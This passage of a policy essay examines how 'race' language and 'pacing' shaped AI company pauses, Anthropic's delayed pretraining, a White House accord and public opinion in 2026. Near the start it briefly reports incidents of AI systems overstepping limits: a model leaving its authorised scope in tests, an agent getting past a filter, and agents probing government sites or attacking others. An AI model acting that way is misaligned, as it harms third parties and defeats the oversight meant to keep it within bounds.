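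| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic: the main training run for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The first four followed an incident or a bad test result. For the third, the Press Trust of India cited the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press cited earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. The two August pauses also came before Amodei's essay, so the essay can't have caused them. All four could have happened without anyone ceasing to believe in a race, because a company that thinks it is racing still has reason to stop when its own system attacks strangers.

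Incidents probably worked by raising estimates of the danger, and that alone can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Amodei wanted every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. In effect, he was asking them all to raise their estimates at once.

Language may still have had an effect. The letter came before the August pauses, and some of OpenAI's own staff signed it. Managers who had heard hundreds of colleagues call for pacing may have found it easier to stop training after an incident than managers who had heard only about winning. The published accounts don't show how much the incidents and the new vocabulary each contributed, because they arrived within weeks of each other.

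### Anthropic's six weeks

Only Anthropic's delay clearly followed the change of language with no new incident in between, although Amodei had given the July attack as one of his reasons for pacing. The company moved the start of *pretraining*, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

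Anthropic also no longer uses a new frontier model for research on more capable models in the first 14 days after training, though it can still use the model for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the six weeks "very substantial" because the top American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. The delay would use up about a fifth of the American lead, based on Epoch AI's average gap of seven months. It is also nearly as long as the median leading model has stayed on top, which is seven weeks.

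Outsiders have little way of checking. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But the same writer found better evidence than Amodei's essay in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. On 26 October the company had told prospective investors there that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. The filing also listed the delay among the company's risks and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic down relative to its competitors.

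Tech Trenches adds a comparison that weakens the case for language as the cause. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, before the letter or either essay, and Amodei later estimated that this probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company had therefore given up more time before it adopted the language of pacing than it did afterwards. (A delayed release isn't quite the same as a delayed training run. The company can keep using an unreleased model itself.)

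Anthropic also kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It did, however, pause the general release of further frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

### Whether anyone went slower

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's first detailed look inside Anthropic. Using internal data from mid-August to late October and staff interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed help from AI explained much of the increase.

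This looks bad for a company that had just called for a slower pace, but METR compared Anthropic with its own past and couldn't observe what it would have done without the essay. The whole period also came before the planned November start of pretraining. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic had removed a good deal from the published report, partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. The redactions make METR's estimate harder to check, and are an example of competition limiting what a company will reveal for the sake of safety.

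METR had arranged this study before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, and ran it separately from their work. By the end of November, Amodei had said that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators too, so the company had at least started to keep its most concrete promise.

Google, by contrast, released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and said that the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. These releases show that Anthropic's restraint didn't stop Google from releasing its own models. They aren't evidence that Google sped up because Anthropic slowed down, since most of the work must have begun before the September essay.

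In November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded publicly by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. Like Amodei's speed limit, these limits would need someone to enforce them. Amodei had concluded by then that only a law could ensure that everyone complied.

Anthropic held back alone for six weeks, which is a player's worst outcome in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. It may have judged that so short a delay would do little harm, or that going ahead with weak security would do more. Rendall and colleagues favour unilateral safety efforts as well as joint ones, and this case suggests that a company might manage them when the delay is short. It is unclear whether any company would hold back alone for a year.

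### An accord and a dialogue with two names

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes describe it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says the accord also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

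Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular exchange that it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". By Washington's account, both sides had agreed to the term, and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. Yet the Chinese statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two names roughly match the countries' earlier plans, since American officials had talked about dominance while Chinese planners had written about spreading AI through industry. The two governments agreed to talk despite using different names, but the difference may matter when they set the agenda.

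Neither agreement required Trump to stop speaking of winning. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed it while the space race was still under way. The Stimson Center counts the treaty among the race's results. Official rivalry didn't end contact between researchers either. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting in March 2026 at which scholars from Fudan University and the US-based Safe AI Forum compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. According to the article, the two governments weren't coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement at the time.

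So race talk doesn't prevent every kind of cooperation. But the accord is voluntary, and a dialogue doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. A government that still wants to win can accept both without giving up much, so its doing so is weak evidence about whether it could accept a binding limit.

### What the public makes of the race

The race frame would matter a great deal in a democracy if voters supported safety rules only when nobody mentioned China. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested something close to this in a survey of 2,000 Americans. All respondents read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" with China was beginning. Some then read a short article arguing that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with or without an appeal to common humanity. Respondents then rated two policies: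 investing more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and cooperating with China even if America lost some of its advantages.

People who read the warning about war agreed more with cooperating than with investing. But GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concludes that communicating the dangers "requires explaining policy trade-offs". Without such an explanation, many people may see no conflict between the two policies. Everyone in the experiment had also read about an arms race, so it couldn't show what would happen without that framing.

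More recent polls also find people who want both. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. Most preferred stricter AI rules even if these made American companies less competitive, and most also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's development. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a survey in which Americans rated the importance of leading in AI from 0 to 10, and concludes that the public broadly shared the White House's view of a competitive race.

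Voters asked to choose between safety and racing often pick safety. TIME reported that a large majority were sceptical of racing ahead without domestic rules to compete with China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result from a poll by the Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, writers and musicians and has an interest in finding support for guardrails. Polls like these show that a politician can mention China and still find voters who want rules. They can't show how much the race frame changes opinion unless they present it to some respondents and not to otherwise similar ones.

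*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studied a related question with a stronger method, including a *conjoint experiment* in seven countries, in which people judged packages of rules whose features varied at random. General support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. It was also higher among people who saw AI as very risky, while political ideology made no clear difference. The link between perceived risk and support is a correlation, but it fits the pattern of the pauses. People want more restraint where they are more afraid of the technology, and the word "race" may matter less than either its critics or its users suppose.

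### What a softer word can hide

Siegler writes that the companies avoid calling their competition a race in public, "but come on. It's a race." If they do avoid the word, a regulator may miss the pressure that makes them careless. Karpf, a critic of the industry, uses the word to argue for regulation. He says the companies are in a race for market share and investors' money, and he wants the government to change those incentives.

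"Pacing" can also make a commercial interest look like a public one. Karpf says that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to postpone the stock market listing, which UA.News says raised $81.3 billion. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions to build the biggest models may no longer be the best sales pitch, in which case slowing down would also be good business. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, fears that established companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. An agreement among competitors to slow product development also resembles conduct that antitrust law exists to stop. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

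These objections count against replacing one vague word with another, but one can describe the competition exactly without calling it a race to be won. A good start is to answer Bauschard's questions about who leads on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. For example, one could tell a senator that American companies are competing for customers, that the best Chinese models have trailed theirs by about seven months, and that nobody knows whether a lead would last. That hides nothing a regulator needs, and it avoids claiming that one side must win everything.

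Describing the competition precisely also makes it easier to test the claims behind a slogan. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that America should beat China by innovating and should "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". This view depends on a factual claim that such rules would slow American companies enough for them to lose the lead. A committee could ask how many weeks each rule would delay them and compare the answer with the size of the American lead. But an exact description is longer than a slogan and much harder to use at a rally, so people may keep saying "race" even if everyone who reads the description agrees with it.

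Other stories about AI can narrow the options too. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster progress, and people who stress the harms AI already causes. They found that each story presents the technology's path as largely fixed, which makes central control, no regulation, or resignation look like the natural response. They studied three texts and no actual decisions, so this is an interpretation rather than a measured effect. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about replacing talk of winning a race with talk of extinction.

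Calls for joint restraint, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's second and third steps, also assume that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it holds back alone. Otherwise each company could slow down by itself, and there would be no need for evaluators, a treaty or a law. Supporters of joint restraint therefore can't tell voters that there is no race at all. They can say that the companies are under pressure to hurry, that many of the people inside them would rather not, and that an agreement might let them slow down. Even this carries a risk, because joint restraint depends on trust between rivals. Each time a laboratory says it can't slow down because of its rivals, it gives them another reason to doubt that it will. A laboratory would be more credible if it said what it will do and let an outsider check.
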